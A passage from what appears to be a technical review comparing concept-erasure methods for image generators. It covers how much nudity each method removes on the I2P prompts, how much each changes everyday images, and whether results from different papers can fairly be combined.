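A formula can only act on the embeddings an editor gives it, so it may miss prompts that lead to the concept in other words. The usual test is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of prompts that can produce nudity or violence without explicitly asking for it. An editor erases "nudity", generates images from these prompts, and counts the share in which a detector called NudeNet finds nudity. The table combines detection rates and FIDs from Sun and colleagues with editing times from Li and colleagues. FID measures the change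 in images generated from 1,000 everyday captions.

| | Images with nudity | FID on everyday captions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 52% | – | – |
| UCE | 24% | 38.60 | 1.2 |
| MACE | 21% | 52.78 | 55 |
| SPEED | 20% | 37.82 | 3.6 |
| RECE | 14% | 40.37 | 1.5 |
| OCE | 11% | 38.31 | – |
| EraseFlow | 4% | 42.33 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 4% | 57.22 | 15,860 |

UCE removes about half of the nudity and OCE about four fifths. EraseFlow and AdvUnlearn, both fine-tuning methods, remove more than nine tenths. AdvUnlearn takes over four hours and changes everyday images far more than the closed-form methods do. EraseFlow reaches the same removal rate with an FID only 4 points above OCE's, so fine-tuning can erase this much without changing everyday images as much as AdvUnlearn does.

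UCE's result is consistent with its formula, because a prompt that only implies nudity may overlap little with the embedding of "nudity". Training can also change the layers that process the image itself, so it can suppress the content regardless of the prompt's wording. ESD-U was designed for such cases. These points don't explain why OCE does so much better than UCE, and the experiments don't isolate a cause.

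Part of the gap between 24% and 11% could come from combining two sets of measurements. The rates and FIDs for UCE, MACE, RECE, SPEED and AdvUnlearn are identical in the two papers, so Sun and colleagues probably took them from Li and colleagues and measured OCE themselves. The two groups also found very different results for UCE on celebrities, so one group would need to run both methods to confirm the gap.

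Prompts designed to bring back an erased concept can succeed against both closed-form and fine-tuned edits. Edits that resist these prompts better usually take more computing time or reduce image quality.

On FLUX, fine-tuning has less of an advantage. FLUX predicts a vector field that carries noise towards an image, and ESD's training target works as well for this field as for predicted noise. Zhang and colleagues left ESD out of their FLUX tests because it works on predicted noise, but Sun and colleagues included it in theirs. The unedited model produced nudity for 44% of the I2P prompts. The rate was 30% with UCE, 23% with either ESD or OCE, and 21% with EraseFlow. OCE erased about as much as ESD and EraseFlow but changed other images much less, with an FID on everyday captions of 26.29, compared with 40.64 for EraseFlow and 55.43 for ESD. None of the four methods removed much more than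 half of the nudity.
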